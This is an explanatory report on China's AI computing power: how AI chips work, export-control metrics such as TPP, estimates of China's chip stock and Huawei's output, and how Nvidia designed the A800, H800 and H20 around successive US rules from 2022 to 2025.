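# China's access to computing power for AI and its place in national strategy

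## Computing power, AI chips and export controls: the basics

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out the calculations needed to build and use AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, and data centres hold thousands of them. China has many capable AI developers but too few of these chips. Its factories make fewer than its companies want, and the United States restricts what those companies can buy or rent elsewhere. The Chinese government treats the shortage as a problem for both economic development and national security.

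More compute has tended to produce more capable models because developers could train larger models on more data, and errors fell fairly regularly as compute increased. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Compute also limits how many people can use the finished model, since every answer requires further calculations. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats the quantity of chips as a key factor in research, training and deployment. Better algorithms can get more out of a given number of chips, but a rival with more chips can often use the same algorithms.

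### Inside an AI chip

Most of what an AI chip does is multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, over and over. A language model consists of billions of stored numbers, called weights, arranged in grids. Running the model means multiplying those grids by the numbers that represent the input text. Engineers first developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for games. GPUs suit AI work better than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor because thousands of these multiplications can happen at the same time, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains.

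The arithmetic happens on the logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp. A technical note, *peak FLOPS*, calculates the speed of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The H100 has 528 units for matrix arithmetic. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so the chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second. That figure is for 16-bit numbers, which take up 16 binary digits. With 8-bit numbers, which are less exact, the speed doubles.

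A logic die can hold very little data, so a model's weights are stored next to it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacks of memory dies around the processor. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, the H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five HBM stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H200 therefore holds 141 gigabytes, 76% more than the H100, and moves 4.8 trillion bytes a second between memory and processor, 43% more, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

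DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, takes up about 300 gigabytes in compressed form, so two H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, cannot hold it. Large models have to be spread over many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. If the links between them are slow, even fast chips spend much of their time idle. Nvidia's own links join eight H200s into a group at 900 gigabytes a second per chip, counting both directions, and a slower network connects the groups.

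Most AI code relies somewhere on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, which includes a compiler and large libraries of ready-made routines. The Chinese company Huawei has built a counterpart, CANN, for its Ascend chips. *MindVL* (2025), which describes the training of a model on Ascend, matches the two platforms layer by layer, from driver to operator library, but concludes that simply adapting CUDA-based frameworks brings high costs and lost performance.

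But the chips themselves work differently. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), Ascend programmers must manually divide data into tiles that fit a small on-chip buffer, manage the queues that move those tiles, and specify where one stage must wait for another. They also have far less published code to learn from.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, gives a rare account of how much work it takes to move models to Huawei's Ascend chips. Yu set up two demanding workloads on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips and found the job "far from a recompile". It took twelve patches to Huawei's version of a common serving program. Yu had to leave off several features that raise speed because they caused crashes or wrong results, and device faults under sustained load killed the process and forced restarts. The system eventually worked, and the ported multimodal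 model scored as well as the reference version or better. Yu tested only one server and chose models that strain the least mature parts of Huawei's software, so a simpler model would presumably be easier to move. AI agents may also reduce the work. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses them to port and tune training code for the Ascend 910C, across five workloads that range from image classification to language models.

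### Training and inference

To train a model, the developer repeatedly feeds it text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts its weights. Because the text already exists, the chip can process thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together and use each weight many times after fetching it from memory. Training speed is therefore usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate.

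By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate, would finish in about 18 days. With 1,000 chips, training would take six months, and the model could be out of date by the time it was finished.

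Inference is the running of a finished model for its users, and it has two phases. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare the first, prefill, to training, because the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel and is often limited by how fast it can calculate. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot produce them in parallel and must read the weights from memory again for each one.

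*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decoding at only about two operations per byte of weights read. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can do roughly 412 operations for every byte it reads. Serving a single user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. If the model had 70 billion 8-bit weights, that user could get at most about 69 tokens a second, and a faster logic die would not raise that limit.

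Operators recover much of the waste by batching, so that one pass through the weights serves many users. But the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, which stores a record of its text so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this work stays limited by memory bandwidth whatever the batch size. More memory also helps by leaving room for more users. Nvidia reported that the H200 ran a 70-billion-weight model 1.9 times as fast as the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed, with the H200 handling batches of 32 and the H100 batches of 8.

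GPU memory has long improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A country short of HBM therefore has a serious problem with inference, even if it can make good logic dies.

### The supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The first step is design, which Nvidia leads. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google second and Huawei fifth. Designers use specialised software to lay out and simulate circuits, and American firms dominate that field.

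Nvidia owns no chip factories. The factories that make its designs need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can partly match them by splitting a pattern into several simpler exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, likens this to overlaying several rough stencils to make one detailed picture. American and Japanese firms lead in most of the other equipment, such as the tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material.

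Fabrication is the second most concentrated stage, after EUV lithography. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all types of chips, so they can't be used to estimate how many AI chips SMIC can make.

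HBM comes almost entirely from three companies. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 50% and 33% of the market in the same quarter, and the American firm Micron held 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's CXMT had 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks, but does not appear in the HBM ranking. Packaging then joins the logic die and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC also leads in packaging, and both its packaging capacity and the supply of HBM have run short.

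The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An H200 draws about 1.37 kilowatts of electricity, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need 137 megawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a worldwide total of over 10 gigawatts. Electricity is the one stage where China is clearly ahead, generating more than twice as much as the United States.

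### Measuring chips

US export rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, BIS for short, is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

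MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. For the H200 at 16 bits, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it is 1,979 × 8, which is almost exactly the same. Where the results differ, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's specifications list the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure used here, because Nvidia assumes that half the values in a grid are zeros the chip can skip. TPP excludes that assumption.

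The main threshold in the 2025 text is a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest controls if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several smaller ones.

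TPP doesn't count memory, so a chip with modest arithmetic performance and plenty of HBM can have a low TPP and still be very good at inference. BIS controls HBM sold separately if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of the type used in the H100 moves up to 819 gigabytes a second, so it would have to cover about 410 square millimetres, several times its actual area, to stay within that limit.

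Analysts use chip-equivalents to count a mixed stock of chips. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak 8-bit speed as one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. Some estimates use the newer and faster B300 as the unit, which gives a smaller number for the same stock. Like TPP, these units don't account for memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100 even though it has more memory.

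### How a US export control works

Ansari says governments that want to influence AI focus on chips because large computing sites are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and chips are easy to count. Data and algorithms are much harder to control in these ways.

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) sets out these factors for companies.

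The first two questions work together. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, in which advanced AI chips and HBM fall under entry 3A090. A chart then shows which entries need a licence for which countries. The other two questions can lead to a licence requirement for goods that would otherwise not need one. An exporter may need a licence to send even ordinary items to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, or to a buyer who plans a prohibited use, such as in certain supercomputers.

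When an export requires a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. For AI chips, BIS requires a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, and generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. The same rule can therefore allow large exports or block them entirely, depending on how officials treat the applications.

US export controls would achieve little if they covered only American-made goods, since the chips come from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend the controls to goods made abroad with American technology. An item can fall under them if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product.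 Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so in practice the rules reach nearly all of them.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP above 4,800 and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The factory needs a US licence because it uses American equipment, the chip is on the list, and the buyer has its headquarters in China. This is true even though no American company is party to the sale, and it would still be true if the buyer wanted the chips delivered to a third country. Remote access, which means renting time on chips that someone else owns abroad, is a separate legal question because no chip changes hands. The foreign direct product rule would not cover a plant with no American technology anywhere in its production line. That gives China a strong reason to pursue self-reliance, its policy of making critical technologies without inputs that a foreign government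 can cut off.

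## How much AI computing power China has

Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips in China. Smugglers hide their sales, cloud companies keep their customer lists private, and the government releases a national total with almost no explanation. Estimates by several research groups for around the start of 2026 range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and they differ mostly because the groups count different things.

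### The stock of chips

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of all the leading AI chips sold in recent years, or about 1 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide. Google alone had about 5 million. The estimate includes only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, so it leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the output of China's smaller chip designers.

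*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, tries to include all of these. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of that is inside China: 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from ten Chinese chip designers, and the rest from smuggling. Chinese firms rent the remaining million or so abroad. ChinaTalk calls this rented part "the mother of all uncertainties" and is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

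Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents inside the country. ChinaTalk's estimate is close, at 1.8 million, but it is not independent because it uses Epoch AI's figures for legal imports and Huawei.

Customs records also give a good idea of where advanced AI chips end up, because almost all of them go through Taiwan for packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. These shares imply that the average AI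 chip in China is a little more than half as powerful as the world average.

Smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers would account for most of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to the lower figure, and ChinaTalk estimates that the smaller designers' chips would add about one more.

Estimates of the US lead over China in computing power also vary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one. The ratio falls to about five to one if the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are counted as China's.

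Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies had bought legally or obtained from Huawei by the end of 2025.

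All these totals probably undervalue Nvidia's H20, because H100-equivalents leave out memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference (running models). If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. China's shortage is therefore probably less severe for running models than for training them.

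### The official figure

The Chinese government reports what it calls intelligent computing capacity, meaning capacity for AI. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), it reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that equals about 2.2 million H100s:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million

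Xinhua does not give the precision, which greatly affects how many H100s the figure represents. At the H100's 8-bit speed, which is double its 16-bit speed, 2,185 EFLOPS would equal only 1.1 million H100s. Chinese planners have also used 32-bit numbers, as in an earlier national target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). But an H100 performs only about 67 trillion full 32-bit operations a second, and 2,185 EFLOPS at that precision would take some 33 million H100s. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, so the official figure can't be a 32-bit one.

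The choice between 8 and 16 bits is harder, but an earlier official figure helps. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. At 8 bits, that would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Chinese companies had obtained through legal purchases and domestic production alone. At 16 bits, it would be about 1.6 million, not far below the outside estimates of 1.8 to 2 million. The 16-bit reading is therefore more likely, although a government count might well miss chips that their owners would rather not report.

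Xinhua also leaves out the age of the chips and how much they are used. A chip from 2020 adds its full rated speed to the total, even if it has too little memory for current models. A data centre without customers adds as much as a busy one. Outside researchers have no good way to check. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on verified computing clusters and treated its figures for China as lower bounds because coverage was limited and the data opaque.

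Growth in China's computing power may have slowed, based on the official figures. The 177% growth rate implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. China would then have added about 800 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025 and about 600 in the first half of 2026. This assumes that officials counted the same way each time, which the figures don't confirm.

### New supply in 2026

*Where Will China Get Its Compute in 2026?*, an analysis on the website The Substrate, gives a median estimate of about 320,000 B300-equivalents for the compute China acquires in one year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The compute comes from legal imports, domestic chips, dies that Chinese companies obtain abroad, and smuggling.

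The total comes from a simulation. For each uncertain quantity, such as how many imports the two governments will allow, the analyst sets a range of plausible values and decides how likely each one is. A computer then draws one value for each quantity, calculates the amount from each of the four sources and adds them up. It repeats this many times, and the median is the total that half of the runs exceed.

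The medians of the four sources do not add up to 320,000 because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, if two independent sources each have a 60% chance of supplying nothing and a 40% chance of supplying 100,000 chips, the median for each is zero. But the chance that both supply nothing is only 36%, so the median for the two together is 100,000.

Real estimates show the same effect to a lesser degree, because the amount from a source can exceed expectations by far more than it can fall short of them. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggled chips are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which add up to 639,000, but its median for both years together is 663,000. ChinaTalk added the medians of its categories, so its total of 2.8 million may be slightly too low.

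Legal imports were the hardest source to predict because they depended on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, but Feith (2026) testified to a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that China had received none as of April. Later reports describe about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing has held back from Chinese buyers. About 3.9 H200s equal one B300 in total performance, so these chips are worth about 155,000 B300s. That is almost half of the median estimate for the whole year, and slightly more than the bottom of its 90% interval.

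China could reach 320,000 B300-equivalents without H200s if smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 230,000 B300-equivalents. That figure covers Huawei's part of two of the four sources, since some of its chips contain dies from abroad. Smuggling would add about 125,000, for a total of roughly 350,000. The total would be just over 500,000 if the chips in Hong Kong also reached their buyers.

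The original median therefore still looks reasonable, but China would reach it with far fewer legal imports than US policy allowed. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this revision, because prosecutors have broken up several large operations and the trade may have shrunk.

The official figures give a similar number. If China added 600 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, that is about 600,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, or a yearly rate of about 310,000 B300-equivalents. The data are too rough to support such a close match, but the agreement makes a total several times larger or smaller less likely.

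The conversion from H200s to B300s is also based only on arithmetic speed. IFP finds a much smaller practical gap between the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. It estimates that the two are nearly equal for many inference jobs and that Blackwell clusters have a 1.5-fold advantage in training. It also estimates that a Chinese lab using H200s could match an American training cluster at about 50% extra cost. The figure of 155,000 therefore probably understates how much the chips in Hong Kong are worth to a Chinese company.

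### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's legal sales stopped. Analysts in Washington often compare the two companies' output to show how far China is from replacing American chips.

The best-known comparison is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the performance of each chip. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025, with growth of 50% in each of the next two years. His median case for Huawei, taken from the high end of public estimates, was 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. He also ran an aggressive case with twice as many Huawei chips.

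Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's output came to 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculated that Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Feith's testimony, from the Hudson Institute, uses an IFP estimate that compares Huawei's production with all American production, including chips from companies such as Google and AMD. Epoch AI made a separate estimate in 2026, based on how much memory of each type Huawei could obtain.

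| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 1 million to 2 million chips | Nvidia: 6.75 million chips | about 2% to 4% |
| IFP, in Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | US production: 6.89 million B300-equivalents | about 1% to 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents | under 4% |

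McGuire and Feith both argue for strict export controls, and a low figure for Huawei helps their case. McGuire's chip counts were too low. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which was McGuire's extreme case and twice the highest public estimate at the time. But Epoch AI still puts Huawei's total computing power for 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the far end of its confidence intervals, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

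Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, about 230,000 B300-equivalents, is also well above IFP's maximum of 160,000. This may be partly because half of the chips Epoch AI counts use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity. Other chips rely on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

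The ratio leaves out much of China's supply. By ChinaTalk's count, other Chinese designers account for almost a quarter of domestic computing power, so including them would raise the ratio from 4% to about 5%. Chinese companies also still get Nvidia chips by other routes. These sources explain how China can have about 10% of the world's compute when its main chip designer makes a few percent of Nvidia's output. The production figures matter more for the future, because China's share of the world total would fall each year if it had to rely on its own chips alone.

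### Chips, money and software

Several Chinese executives have said that they are short of chips. IFP quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as saying that money had "never been the problem" for his company and blaming "bans on shipments of advanced chips". McGuire notes that DeepSeek again described compute as its main constraint in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly said much the same. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) described a similar mood.

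IFP, McGuire and Feith all want to keep the export controls, so they have a reason to repeat such remarks. Not every Chinese executive agrees with the remarks. In 2025, one at Huawei said that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though Huawei also has a reason to say so because it wants Chinese companies to buy its chips.

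An AI developer may also feel short of chips no matter how many it has. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes 2023 interviews in which Liang said that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had always tried to deploy as much computing power as possible. The fund went from one GPU to 1,000 by 2019, years before the United States restricted AI chips. American companies also want more chips than they can get.

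The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that if they had a good legal alternative. According to IFP, when the H20 was on offer in 2025, three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, even though Nvidia had deliberately weakened the chip.

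Limited capital is the most serious alternative to export controls as an explanation for Chinese labs' lack of compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to both, especially at start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

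McGuire accepts that there is a spending gap, and puts investment by American cloud companies at seven times that of their Chinese competitors. But he thinks Chinese companies spend little on data centres because they can't get the chips to fill them. The H20 orders support this view for the largest firms, since three companies committed $16 billion to one weakened product. The orders are much less useful as evidence about start-ups, which might not be able to afford large clusters even in an open market.

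The two explanations also overlap, because the controls make compute more expensive. Epoch AI assumes that the best version of Huawei's current chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's cost disadvantage is much smaller for some inference work.

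Software makes the shortage worse but explains only a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese developers kept ordering Nvidia's weakened chips in large numbers while Huawei was increasing its own production. Huawei's Ascend 910C gives some idea of how much performance is lost to software. On paper it has about 77% of the H100's speed, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well.

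If all Chinese-made chips lose about a fifth of their rated performance to imperfect software, the total loss is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Perfect software would then increase the useful stock inside China by a little over a tenth, but the United States would still have several times as much compute.

Poor use of existing chips could matter much more. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates China's computing power from the work its AI systems do. It estimates that inference, from chatbots to surveillance, needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity raises this to 431,000. Training needs another 128,000 or so, for a minimum of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million.

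This matches ChinaTalk's other estimate almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence because the 20% utilization figure comes from conversations and educated guesses. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. If 20% is right, raising utilization to 30% would get as much extra work out of the existing chips as adding 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The full gain is unrealistic because some of the idle chips are in transit, awaiting installation or between training runs. Fast-growing American companies have idle chips for the same reasons.

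Better use of China's existing chips would also help training less than inference. A developer can serve customers from many separate sites with older or slower chips, but to train a leading model it needs a large number of good chips close together. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate assumes that Chinese labs train on their best hardware, such as smuggled Blackwells and H800s, which Nvidia built for China before the H20. China may therefore have enough chips to run its chatbots but too few suitable ones to train their successors quickly.

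## The US chip rules of 2022 to 2025 and the chips Nvidia made to fit them

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China as a whole in October 2022. Before that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it had mostly restricted sales to particular companies, such as Huawei. Over the next three years Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just outside the rules, and each time US officials later restricted them too. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia sell one of them again in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

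### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required exporters to get a licence only for AI chips that met two thresholds. The chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, which takes about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to most applications.

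According to McGuire, this put the threshold at the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The rule also covered the newer and much faster H100. BIS had a good reason to include link speed, since it affects how well many chips can train one model together. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links without reducing the chip's processing speed.

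To fit the US rules, Nvidia made the A800, a version of the A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the H100, whose links run at 900. The Congressional Research Service puts the H800's links at 400 gigabytes a second, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts them at 300.

Slower links between chips reduce training speed by a smaller percentage than the cut in link speed. Suppose the chips in a cluster spend 10% of a training run exchanging data. Cutting link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the exchanges take 1.5 times as long, which lengthens the whole run by only 5%. A cut from 900 to 400 GB/s lengthens it by about 12.5%. Engineers can reduce the delay further by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Nvidia sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the United States stopped the sales,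 according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, and DeepSeek used H800s to train its best-known models.

### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could be almost as good for training as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added the performance density test to stop companies from avoiding the controls by splitting a large chip into smaller ones.

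The revision also created a lower tier for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Exporters of these chips had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether they needed a licence.

| Date | Data-centre chips covered | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 GB/s or more | Licence |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence |
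| October 2023 | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |
| April 2025 | The H20 and similar chips, through letters to their makers | Licence |

BIS also tried to block purchases through other countries. It had seen reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips and run data centres abroad. Exporters now needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on renting out chips through the cloud but did not restrict it.

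The revised limits covered the A800 and H800 and, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), Intel's Gaudi2. *All In* interpreted the revision as a message to chip designers that they shouldn't "even bother" making powerful chips for China, because the rules would be extended to cover them. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said of any chip redesigned around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

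### The H20

Nvidia still made another chip for China, the H20, which used the same basic design as the H100 with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368. That was just under the 2,400 at which a chip with a die that size would have required a notification. Its performance density was 2.9, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), just under the other notification limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 without even notifying BIS.

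The table compares the chips. TPP and density for the A100 and H100 follow from Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
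| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

With link speed no longer part of the test, Nvidia could again use fast links in the H20. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reported a link speed of 900 gigabytes a second in the chip's early specifications. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes against 80.

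This made the H20 a very good chip for inference but a poor one for training, where it is about 6.7 times slower than the H100. Training the 70-billion-weight model would take 10,000 H20s about four months, compared with 18 days for 10,000 H200s.

When a model writes an answer for one user, however, memory bandwidth determines the speed. The H20 can read 70 gigabytes of model weights 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 is 19% faster. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, one of the first analyses of the H20, gives a similar figure of just over 20%.

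The H20's advantage over the H100 depends on how operators use it. At about 45 simultaneous users, the H20's slower arithmetic would cancel out its faster memory, and with more users the H100 would perform better. Long conversations favour the H20 again because they have larger key-value caches.

BIS had reasons to restrict inference less tightly than training. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists three aims behind the rules: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or finding substitutes, and to protect American revenue by still allowing sales of less advanced chips. A chip that was bad at training seemed to fit the third aim. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* defends the sales on this ground and calls the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development".

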